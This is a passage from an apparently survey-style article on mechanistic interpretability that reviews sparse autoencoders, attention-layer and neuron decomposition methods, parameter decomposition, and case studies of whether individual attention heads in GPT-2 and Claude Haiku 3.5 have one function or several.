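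| Neuron that responds to floppy ears | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron that responds to poetry and dice | 2 | 1 |

The two heads in the table write the same vectors, so they produce the same dictionary, just as ablating either one would do the same damage.

Dictionary entries can still help if a researcher uses them to describe the head's inputs and compares them after multiplying by the key weights, as Luger and colleagues did. If the entries for "the name that should come next" and "the correct option" are similar after this multiplication, that is evidence that the head uses a single matching rule, however many entries its output contains.

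### What autoencoders find in untrained networks

Similar entries appear in different networks, which is a reason to think they are real. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different random starting weights and matched each entry from one with the most similar entry from the other. The activations of matched entries had a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both networks trained on the same text, which could explain the agreement.

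In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 entries and had another language model write an explanation of each one. That language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the entry.

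In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell close to chance in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network apparently preserves enough information about its input for an SAE to find entries with clear explanations. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, consistent with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer transformer.

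In random networks, most entries at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens, whereas in trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

An SAE could find clear entries for a head that training has given no function. Even with random weights, the head's OV circuit turns "Anna" into one vector and "C" into another, so the SAE could find an entry for each. This extrapolates from Heap and colleagues, who studied the residual stream rather than the outputs of single heads. Still, a researcher who counts a component's entries should repeat the count after randomising its weights. Entries that respond to many different words with a common meaning would be better evidence that the component has learned something.

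Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network does perform a simple computation, because it preserves or even amplifies the sparse structure of its input. An SAE may describe that computation correctly, so an accurate description can still give us very little information about what a component is for.

### Splitting a layer into single-direction heads

An attention layer's output alone does not show why its heads attended where they did. Low-Rank Sparse Attention includes this step. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads and trained them to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. Each small head can write in only one direction. At position i, it computes

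zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (w_v · xⱼ)

and adds zᵢ times a fixed vector w_o to the output. Here αᵢⱼ is its attention to position j, and w_v is the direction it reads there. Only the small heads with the largest z at a position contribute. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced 32, with 128 active.

The results in Pythia-160M look like a real case of the copying example. One small head continues repeated sequences when the next word is "you", another when it is "ve" (as in "I've"), and another when it is a last name. This division is weak evidence about whether the original heads had one function, because each small head can write only one direction and so cannot copy every word.

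About a quarter of the small heads were spread over several original heads. The small head for "you" came almost equally from two heads in the same layer. He et al. treat such cases as evidence of superposition among attention heads. But both original heads were induction heads, and any head that copies repeated words would contribute to copying "you". The spread could therefore reflect two heads with the same general function.

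The attention patterns could be more informative than the outputs. If the small heads for "you", "ve" and last names all used one matching rule, a general description would fit them well. He and colleagues made groups of small heads share query and key weights. Heads in the same group often had related functions, though some groups had no clear theme. But they chose this sharing to save parameters, so it does not show that the original heads had the same groups.

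In one arithmetic example, several small heads make sense only together. When Llama-3.1-8B completes "36+62=", three small heads carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Each head can be described clearly on its own, but "carries the first number" describes the group and is shorter than a list of the three descriptions.

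### Rotating one neuron's weights

ROTATE (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*) divides a single neuron without running the network on any text. It first multiplies one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, by the matrix U that turns a residual stream into scores for words. Neurons with one clear concept tend to have very high scores for a few words and low scores for the rest. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, captures this pattern.

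The method rotates w into a new vector v and trains the rotation to minimise

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours vectors that affect few words, and the rest of the formula keeps v close to the original weights. Avrahamy and colleagues call each resulting vector a channel. They then exclude the words that contributed most to the channel's kurtosis and repeat the search, 50 times for each weight vector. They choose the number of searches in advance, so the number of channels does not measure how many functions a neuron has.

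The objective also favours narrow descriptions. If a vector gives k words in a vocabulary of V words the same high score and all others a score near zero, its kurtosis is about V/k. A channel for one breed of dog therefore has three times the kurtosis of a channel that covers three breeds equally. The requirement to stay close to w limits this bias but does not remove it.

More useful evidence comes from removing channels. Avrahamy and colleagues studied 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They matched each strongly activating text to one of the neuron's input channels and then removed that channel from the neuron's weights:

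w_ablated = w − (w · v)v

The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the removed channel and stayed close to normal on texts that matched other channels.

This result can help distinguish a shared feature from separate ones. Suppose a neuron responds to both spaniels and beagles. If it responds to a feature they share, its weight vector is (1, 0, 0), where the first coordinate represents floppy ears, and the spaniel and beagle vectors are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, 1)/√2. If it responds to each breed separately, its weight vector is (0, 1, 1)/√2, and the spaniel and beagle vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The table shows the share of the neuron's original response that remains after removing the spaniel direction.

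| Input | Shared feature | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0% | 0% |
| Beagle | 50% | 100% |

The measured responses are closer to the last column, so these neurons seem to read many of their channels through separate directions. But those channels could still be related. For example, a neuron could read twenty floppy-eared breeds through twenty directions, and "floppy-eared dogs" would still be a much shorter description than a list of the breeds. That description would fail only for a floppy-eared breed that the neuron had not learned.

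The channels' descriptions are also imperfect. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write texts that did and did not match a channel's description, then tested whether the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of features from existing SAEs and 17% to 25% of random descriptions.

Channels in a neuron's output weights are weaker evidence of separate functions, because an active neuron always uses all of them at once. Removing one channel did make its associated words 87% to 90% less common when a language model decoded the output vector, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common.

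### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts and identifies the few parts that each input requires. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, the first version, from 2025, divided a network's full set of weights into several sets, each as large as the original, that add up to the original. This required a lot of memory, because each part took as much as the whole network. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, from later that year, used much smaller parts and random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and applied the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

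Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix that measures how much of the direction V_c is in its input and outputs that amount of the direction U_c. A weight matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second network estimates each part's importance g at each token, from 0 for a part that makes no difference to 1 for a necessary part. Training then multiplies each part by a number between g and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms.

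| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random ablation | Changes in the model's predictions when unimportant parts vary at random |
| Adversarial ablation | Changes in the predictions under the most damaging combination that a search finds |
| Minimality | Using many parts at once, through the sum of g^p over all parts and tokens |
| Frequency | Using the same part on many tokens |
| Fit to the weights | Any difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts |

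The ablation terms discourage the kind of splitting that occurs in SAEs. Suppose a matrix copies any two-dimensional vector unchanged. Two parts are enough, one that copies along (1, 0) and one that copies along (0, 1). Someone could add a third part that copies only along (0.71, 0.71) and mark it as the only important part for the input (0.71, 0.71). The output would be correct with the other two parts off, but with them on it would be (1.41, 1.41), twice what it should be. The ablation terms penalise this error because they require the output to stay correct whichever unimportant parts are on.

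In the language model, about 10,000 parts were in use across 24 weight matrices, with an average of 205 at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The number of transcoder entries in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. In one type of transcoder, 57.0% of the entries in a small dictionary had more than one close match in a large one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

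This is an advantage over SAEs, but it does not mean that the parts are the network's true units. A 20-step search for damaging ablations found ones that changed the model's predictions moderately, by a KL divergence of 0.83. A 320-step search found ones that changed them by 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with nonzero importance, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training.

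The method also found somewhat different parts when rerun from a different random start. On average, the best match for a part's input direction had a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical, and the best match for its output direction had 0.48. Standard transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition, since it may have many equally faithful ones.

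### When one part has two jobs

A part can be polysemantic even though it reads and writes only one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input was strongly positive or strongly negative along V_c. They added the frequency term to separate such jobs. For each part, this term is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s)

where s is roughly the number of tokens on which the part is important. Suppose a part is important on 20 tokens, 10 in stories and 10 in multiple-choice questions. Its cost is 20 log₂ 21, or about 88. Two parts that handle 10 tokens each cost 2 × 10 log₂ 11, or about 69. Splitting the part therefore lowers this term and leaves the minimality term unchanged.

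Splitting the part can bring the same saving even if it has one general function. Suppose it copies "whatever comes next", but stories and questions reach it through separate input directions. Training can then give each direction its own part, and the unused part can stay on without harm because it receives no input. The split fails if stories and questions use the same input direction, since both new parts would then be active in both cases. VPD is therefore sensitive to whether two uses share a direction in the weights, but it does not test whether a common description covers both.

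### Parts that span several heads

VPD decomposes the query weights of all the heads in a layer together, and does the same for their key weights, so one query part can contribute to the queries of every head. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, most query and key parts had nonzero weights in all six heads.

One query part, important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key part, important on 99.8%, together direct attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect on this pattern. Some parts are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems" has most of its weight in one head, some in a second and a negligible amount elsewhere.

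Nonzero weights alone are weak evidence that a computation spans several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The objective may also favor parts that span several heads. Its minimality term penalizes a part that spans six heads no more than a part in one head, so combining heads that read the same direction lowers the penalty. The ablation is stronger evidence, because its effect appeared in several heads at once.

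These heads may perform one function together, a kind of fragmentation that Luger and colleagues suspected but could not confirm. But the heads' OV circuits mostly read different directions from the tokens they attend to, so each head may carry its own kind of information from the previous token. If so, the heads share a matching rule, but each has a complete function of its own.

The same query part also combines with a key part for punctuation and line breaks to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. One head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and also attends to these boundaries. If behaviours count as one function only when the same weights do the same work, this head has one function on the query side and two on the key side.

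### Grouping parts into mechanisms

Each part is so small that a mechanism may need several of them. At least six parts in one MLP matrix respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The copying matrix from the earlier example needs two parts for one operation. Counting functions therefore requires deciding which parts belong together, which raises the level-of-description problem again.

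A case from the same attention layer shows how hard the decision can be. The query part for verbs such as "is" works with two key parts, one that responds to "it" and another that responds to "there", "here" and "it". Together they help the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Both key parts tend to occur with the same four value parts, which determine what information the heads move, but a fifth occurs mainly with the second key part. The key parts could share one description, "finds the word before the verb in phrases like these", or have separate ones, "finds 'it'" and "finds 'there', 'here' or 'it'". Bushnaq and colleagues describe their roles as overlapping but somewhat specialised.

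They also propose an automatic method, which merges parts if doing so shortens the description of what the network uses. The length is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of parts in it. Naming a group takes log₂ k bits, and α sets the cost of each part inside it. For two single parts that are important equally often, merging shortens the description if

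α < c/(1 − c) × (log₂ k)/2

where c is the share of one part's uses in which the other is also important. With 1,024 groups, log₂ k is 10. If two parts occur together half of the time, the limit is 5. The method therefore merges them into one mechanism if α is 1 and keeps them apart if α is 10. Bushnaq and colleagues choose α by hand and say that they did not tune it carefully.

The head that copies names in stories and answers in multiple-choice questions may use one part for names and another for answers. If the two parts are never important at the same token, c is 0. The limit is then also 0, so no positive α would merge them. A method that groups parts by whether they occur together therefore cannot identify a single general function that uses different parts on different occasions.

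Parts can also be similar in other ways, such as in their effects on the network's output. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ten measures for grouping parts, including coactivation, which measures how often two parts are important together, and Fisher similarity, which compares their effects on the output. A grouping scored 1 if it matched the known mechanisms perfectly and about 0 if it did no better than chance.

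| Test | Coactivation | Fisher similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 decompositions of small trained networks | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Mayner predicted that Fisher similarity would do better on the trained networks, but the result clearly contradicts this. Coactivation failed on the artificial decompositions because it contained no useful information about the planted groups, so Mayner does not treat the second row as evidence that Fisher similarity is a good general alternative.

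In another set of artificial cases, some parts had unrelated triggers but the same effect on the output. Coactivation beat Fisher similarity by 0.48 in these cases, where the correct answer treated parts with different triggers as different mechanisms. If the correct answer had instead treated all parts with the same effect as one mechanism, a measure based on effects would have had the advantage. The correct answer therefore depends on the chosen level of description.

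Nobody knows the true mechanisms of the 67-million-parameter language model, so Mayner used a different test, keeping only the groups that mattered most for each text and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Mayner tried several numbers of groups and chose 1,024, which gave the smallest changes on a separate set of texts. With 1,024 groups, coactivation did better than the two main alternatives. On a prompt that should end with a closing parenthesis, removing the groups selected under coactivation lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 18.3, compared with 4.7 and 5.7 for the alternatives.

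These results support coactivation as a way to find the parts that the model uses together on a given text. They are less relevant to a function that operates across different kinds of text. Grouping the parts for copying names with those for copying options would not improve the score on a story, which needs only name copying, or on a question, which needs only option copying.

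## Attention heads: cases with opposite verdicts

Researchers have studied only a few attention heads closely enough on ordinary text to tell whether each has one function or several. They have reached different verdicts, often because they found behaviour on ordinary text that a narrow study had missed.

### One head behind several narrow findings

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, both numbered from zero, so head 10.7 is in the eleventh layer. This head at first seemed to make the model worse. Wang and colleagues found that, on the indirect-object task, it attends to the correct name and makes that name less likely, so they called it a negative name mover. Olsson and colleagues had already found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of the next word in a repeated sequence. Someone who had read both studies might have listed two functions, each specific to one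 task.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explained both findings with one operation. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. On average, this improves the model's predictions. On the indirect-object task, however, the word that earlier heads copy is the right answer, so the same operation lowers its score. Across several model families, heads that suppressed the correct name also tended to suppress the next word of a repeated sequence.

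The head's weights fit this description for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the OV circuit would write if the head attended to each token in turn. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". To test the QK circuit, they used the direction that represents a prediction of each token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. The match was much worse when the query came from the token's presence in the text, so the head responds to words the model is predicting rather than simply to repeated words.

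### What the figure of 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary web text their description covers. They removed everything from the head's output that copy suppression would not produce, in two steps:

1. Keep the head's contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point, predicts most strongly. Replace the other contributions with their averages.
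2. From each remaining contribution, keep only the part that lowers the score of the token it came from.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of a vector raises the score of "love" and the second coordinate does something else. If the head's contribution from "love" is (−3, 1), the second step keeps (−3, 0). If it is (2, 1), the second step keeps nothing, because the contribution does not suppress the word.

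They then compared the model's predictions with its original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

effect explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_removed

D_reduced is the average divergence with the reduced head, and D_removed is the average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect on the output with its mean. For example, if these were 0.023 and 0.100, the effect explained would be 77%. The measured figure was 76.9%.

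The first step alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and the second alone 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is in what the head writes. Some of it is probably the suppression of related words. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the token the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". A slightly broader description, "suppresses a predicted word and its variants", would cover these cases without adding a function.

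The first step is lenient because it keeps the head's actual attention to the tokens that remain. When McDougall and colleagues instead recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each word, and left the OV circuit intact, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. They can therefore explain what the head does better than when it does it, because its queries contain other, unidentified information that affects where it attends. The errors suggest that this information does not belong to a second function. In 39 of the 57 worst cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word, and McDougall and colleagues think their calculation failed to detect copy suppression there.

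The percentage also depends on the measure. The reduced head preserved 82% of the original head's average effect on the model's loss, but only 45% when the measure was the size of every change, whether helpful or harmful. The same test gave over 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, although head 10.7 scored highest. Its score of 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it would be if heads with other functions scored close to zero.

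### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

The general description has also survived a test against a narrower one, that heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress false statements. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 prompts that state a falsehood and then ask for the fact, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model usually repeated the falsehood. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by ten raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 53%, which might seem to support the narrower description.

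When the first sentence is true, heads that suppress only falsehoods should not make the right answer less likely, but heads that suppress copying should. Campregher and colleagues found evidence for copy suppression. When they replaced the false words with true ones, strengthening the heads reduced the share of correct answers, to under 70% at ten times the normal attention.

The heads' strength also varied with the kind of answer, such as a language or a place. In GPT-2, the most influential heads favoured the same side, true or false, in every category. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, two heads favoured the false word in some categories and the true one in others. Their average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so looking only at the average would have missed them. These two heads are better candidates for having several functions than head 10.7, although nobody has examined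 their matching rules.

Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that complicates ablation. When researchers remove the name movers from the indirect-object circuit, the model predicts the correct name less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

### A survey of all 144 heads

The broadest survey of the same model reached a very different conclusion about most of its heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that about 90% of them perform at least two different tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's combined output, with a section of every dictionary entry for each of the 12 heads, and calculated how much of an entry came from a given head:

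share from head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + … + ‖d_12‖)

Here d_k is head k's section of the entry. For each head, an annotator judged whether the ten entries with the largest share from that head were related.

| Judgement of the ten entries | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Clearly two groups | 4 |
| Other polysemantic heads | 118 |

An annotator can use this criterion to recognise some general functions. The entries for head 8.1 involve copying different prepositions, such as "with", "for" and "from", and the annotator grouped them together. All the main entries for head 6.9 concern induction. In both cases, the common operation is easy to see from the entries.

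Head 5.10 is harder to classify. Each of its ten entries responds to a particular context and makes words related to that context more likely. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could instead be a single general "context" head. The ten entries fit either label, so the verdict depends on how broad a description the annotator accepts.

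Copy suppression could easily fail the criterion too. Kissane and colleagues found entries that each suppress a particular token, with head 10.7 as the largest contributor. An annotator who missed the shared operation would see ten such entries as ten functions. Kissane and colleagues left head 10.7 off their list of notable heads, and they suspected that their late-layer autoencoders were missing some entries for copy-suppression heads.

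Kissane and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads. They argue that one unrelated entry is enough to rule out a single function, while ten related entries might leave out a less prominent role. But an entry may only seem unrelated, and they acknowledge that they could have missed some monosemantic heads, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Their autoencoders described only the heads' outputs, so the survey did not test whether a head selects different content by the same rule.

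Head 10.2 copies digits that appeared earlier, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. Removing it hurt both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer did. Ablation cannot show that the head uses a separate rule for each task, but no single description that covers both is apparent. Copying does not, because the characters in a link need not have appeared before.

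A more precise description of one function distinguishes the two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues noticed that many entries for head 5.1 responded only when at least two words in a row matched an earlier passage. They found examples of such matches in ordinary text and altered them so that only one word matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the word that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Both heads continue repeated sequences, but head 5.1 is better described as continuing sequences after a match of two or more words.

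Kissane and colleagues also helped explain what the induction heads contribute to the indirect-object circuit. The signal about position mainly records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". When they changed the names and their positions but kept this property, the induction layers' outputs still had 93% of their normal effect. Changing only "and" to "alongside" reduced the effect to 43%. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", an induction head at the second "John" would attend to "and", the word after the first "John". If it copies "and" as usual, later heads can use this to identify the repeated name's position. The head may therefore do its ordinary job here, and only the use of its output differs. This account is less direct when the repeated name comes second, because the word after it is then "went".

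### Three behaviours in a line-width head

The clearest case of a head with several functions comes from Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how this model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model keeps a running count of characters, and some of its attention heads compare this count with the line width. One head in an early layer helps measure the width by attending from the end of one line to the end of the previous line.

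Luger and colleagues examined this head on the full distribution and found three behaviours:

- At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break.
- In a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1".
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

These behaviours accounted for most of the examples they saw. To check whether the head treats the three cases differently, they collected the query, key and output for each pair of positions where the head's output was largest. They then plotted each of these three sets of vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three plots, the line breaks, years and long words formed separate clusters.

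Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, because the most visible differences between vectors may not affect attention. Suppose a head has two groups of keys, (1, 5) and (1, −5), and all its queries are (1, 0). PCA would show two clusters far apart, but every key has an attention score of 1, so attention does not depend on which group a key is in. PCA can also leave out a direction in which differences do affect attention. Finding the same clusters in the queries, keys and outputs makes an accidental separation less likely but does not rule it out.

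The head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. One conceivable general description, "attends to the start of the current unit", covers a word, a number and a line, but does not explain why 1987 should differ from 1986. A rule for years does not explain this either. The examples Luger and colleagues first inspected suggested that the behaviour covered all years from 1000 to 1999, and they found the limit only by trying every year in the same prompt.

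They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A more direct test would be to replace it with three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether their combined output matches the original head's.

### The answer-selection head

A head in Claude Haiku 3.5 resembles the hypothetical head that copies names in stories and letters in multiple-choice questions, and it too was first identified in a single task. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the model which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. They wanted to know why certain heads attended to that option.

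Researchers can write the residual stream as a sum of features, so an attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_a Σ_b (W_Q f_a) · (W_K f_b)

Here f_a runs over the features at the current position, each multiplied by its activation, and f_b over those at the earlier position. Errors and constant terms add further pairs. Kamath and colleagues ranked the pairs by size. A feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacted strongly with a feature for a correct answer. Constant terms in the query also favoured correct answers, so the heads tended somewhat to attend to them even without a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to another option produced results that supported this account.

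Luger and colleagues then examined one of these heads on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. Some involved dialogue between two speakers, and others involved labelling the sentiment of a text. In every example they analysed, the OV circuit copied content from the position the head attended to. The QK circuit seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where it was about to produce such content.

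However, the features differed between kinds of text. The query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurred with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one matching rule that covers all these features or a collection of rules that happen to look alike. PCA did not distinguish these possibilities, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

### Comparing features through the head's weights

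Luger and colleagues therefore compared the features using the weights alone. Researchers call the strength of the connection between two features through a head's weights a virtual weight. The comparison has four steps:

1. Take the direction of one feature, such as "correct answer", and multiply it by the head's key weights.
2. Do the same with the other features in a large dictionary.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the first result and each of the others.
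4. Examine the most similar features and check whether they were already similar before the multiplication.

The table gives an invented example. The residual stream has three dimensions, and the key weights turn (x, y, z) into (x + y, 0.2y + z).

| Feature | Direction | Similarity to "correct answer" | Key | Similarity after the key weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
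| Relevant sentiment | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 |
| Year | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

The first two features are unrelated in the residual stream, but the head scores them almost identically. A query of (1, 0) gives both a score of 1, and no query of ordinary size can give them very different scores, even if the sentiment feature never occurs in a multiple-choice question. The comparison therefore covers mixed pairs of queries and keys that ordinary text would not contain, which makes it the closest thing so far to a direct test for a single matching rule.

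For the answer-selection head, the features closest to "correct answer" also mark content as relevant, but in contexts much broader than multiple-choice questions, and they had been nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. The head's query weights gave a similar result. When Luger and colleagues applied the comparison to the line-width head, the features closest to one about years were all about years. This is evidence against a general rule covering years, words and lines, and it shows that the method does not make every head look general.

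Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced. They compared only a handful of features, did not survey the head's behaviour systematically, and still lack a description precise enough to check against every example.

Some features will also be close by chance. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, and a head's keys have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. If the keys had 64 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, the closest of 10 million random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any given direction. Closeness after the key weights is therefore weak evidence by itself. It matters more that the closest features had related meanings, which chance would not explain.

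The comparison also covers one position at a time, whereas attention depends on competition between positions. Suppose two features produce keys in exactly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but one gives a score of 8 and the other a score of 4. If both are present, the first gets 98% of the attention, but if only the second is present and the alternative has a score of 0, the second gets 98%. The head therefore attends to the first feature if it can and otherwise to the second, a rule that the cosine similarity does not reveal. Luger and colleagues say their analysis would miss this kind of logic, and Kamath and colleagues mention the same limit in their earlier work.

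The account of multiple-choice questions that led to this head may also be incomplete. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a forum post about Llama models, points out that a model cannot mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options, because earlier positions have no access to later text. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer whether the question came first or last, in three combinations of model and task where accuracy was at least 90% in both orders. These heads must be able to work without a "correct answer" feature. The result may not apply to Claude Haiku 3.5, and a list of heads does not show how they choose an option. But the answer-selection head could be tested with the question last, and if it still finds the right option, "matches content already marked as relevant" cannot be its whole rule.

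Researchers can now look for similar heads elsewhere. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the tool covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to study matching rules, by splitting the space that queries and keys share into small, interpretable parts. Attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these parts. If correct answers and relevant sentiments used the same part, that would be further evidence for one rule.

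### A head that fits neither verdict

The fourth head is in a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. It attends mostly between places, with some people and sports teams. Its pattern seemed odd at first, because it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for playing for. In a sentence that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. The head seemed to avoid whatever belonged with the current word, so they called this behaviour same-set suppression.

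They tested the idea on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said that all were in a certain country. Four of the cities were in that country, and one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen in 20% of them.

The head's weights show how this happens. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. After this subtraction, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights are applied, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17. The head therefore reverses this positive association and leaves unrelated cities almost unaffected.

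For example, suppose every city starts with a score of 3 and belonging to the country lowers the score by 2. The foreign city stays at 3, while the other four drop to 1. The foreign city then gets e³/(e³ + 4e), or 65%, of the attention, although its own score has not risen.

This is strong evidence for a mechanism, but it does not show how many functions the head has. When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text, they found that some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved several places from the same region with no odd one out. They concluded that same-set suppression is only part of what the head does with places, but could not separate it cleanly from the rest.

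One puzzling example fit better than it first appeared to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A researcher who looked only at the words might have counted this example as a separate function.

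Even here, same-set suppression explains only part of the result. With the other 51 African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median attention was 0.27. This is well above the figure for Zambia, as expected, but far below 0.87, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must matter. In the sentences about cities, the head attended to the item that did not belong, whereas in this text it attended from the odd item to one that fitted the rest. Luger and colleagues regard both patterns as cases of a broader behaviour.

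A broader description of the same-set suppression head might be "attends between things that do not belong together". Kamath and colleagues found heads in the same model that respond to other kinds of mismatch. These heads attend more strongly when the banana in a prompt is red than when it is yellow, and they also help to detect wrong sums. If the broader description fits the same-set suppression head, that head should also respond to a hammer in a list of fruit. But the description would not account for the examples where all the places come from one region.

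## MLP neurons: the dispute of 2026

Most interpretability researchers have considered MLP neurons too polysemantic to study directly. Turner, Wu and Batson still started from this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). By late November, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, had argued that neurons are much easier to describe than the field had assumed.

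### Two examples from 2020

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) supported the older view with two examples from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. InceptionV1 is not a transformer and has no MLP blocks, but its neurons also add up weighted inputs and apply a ReLU.

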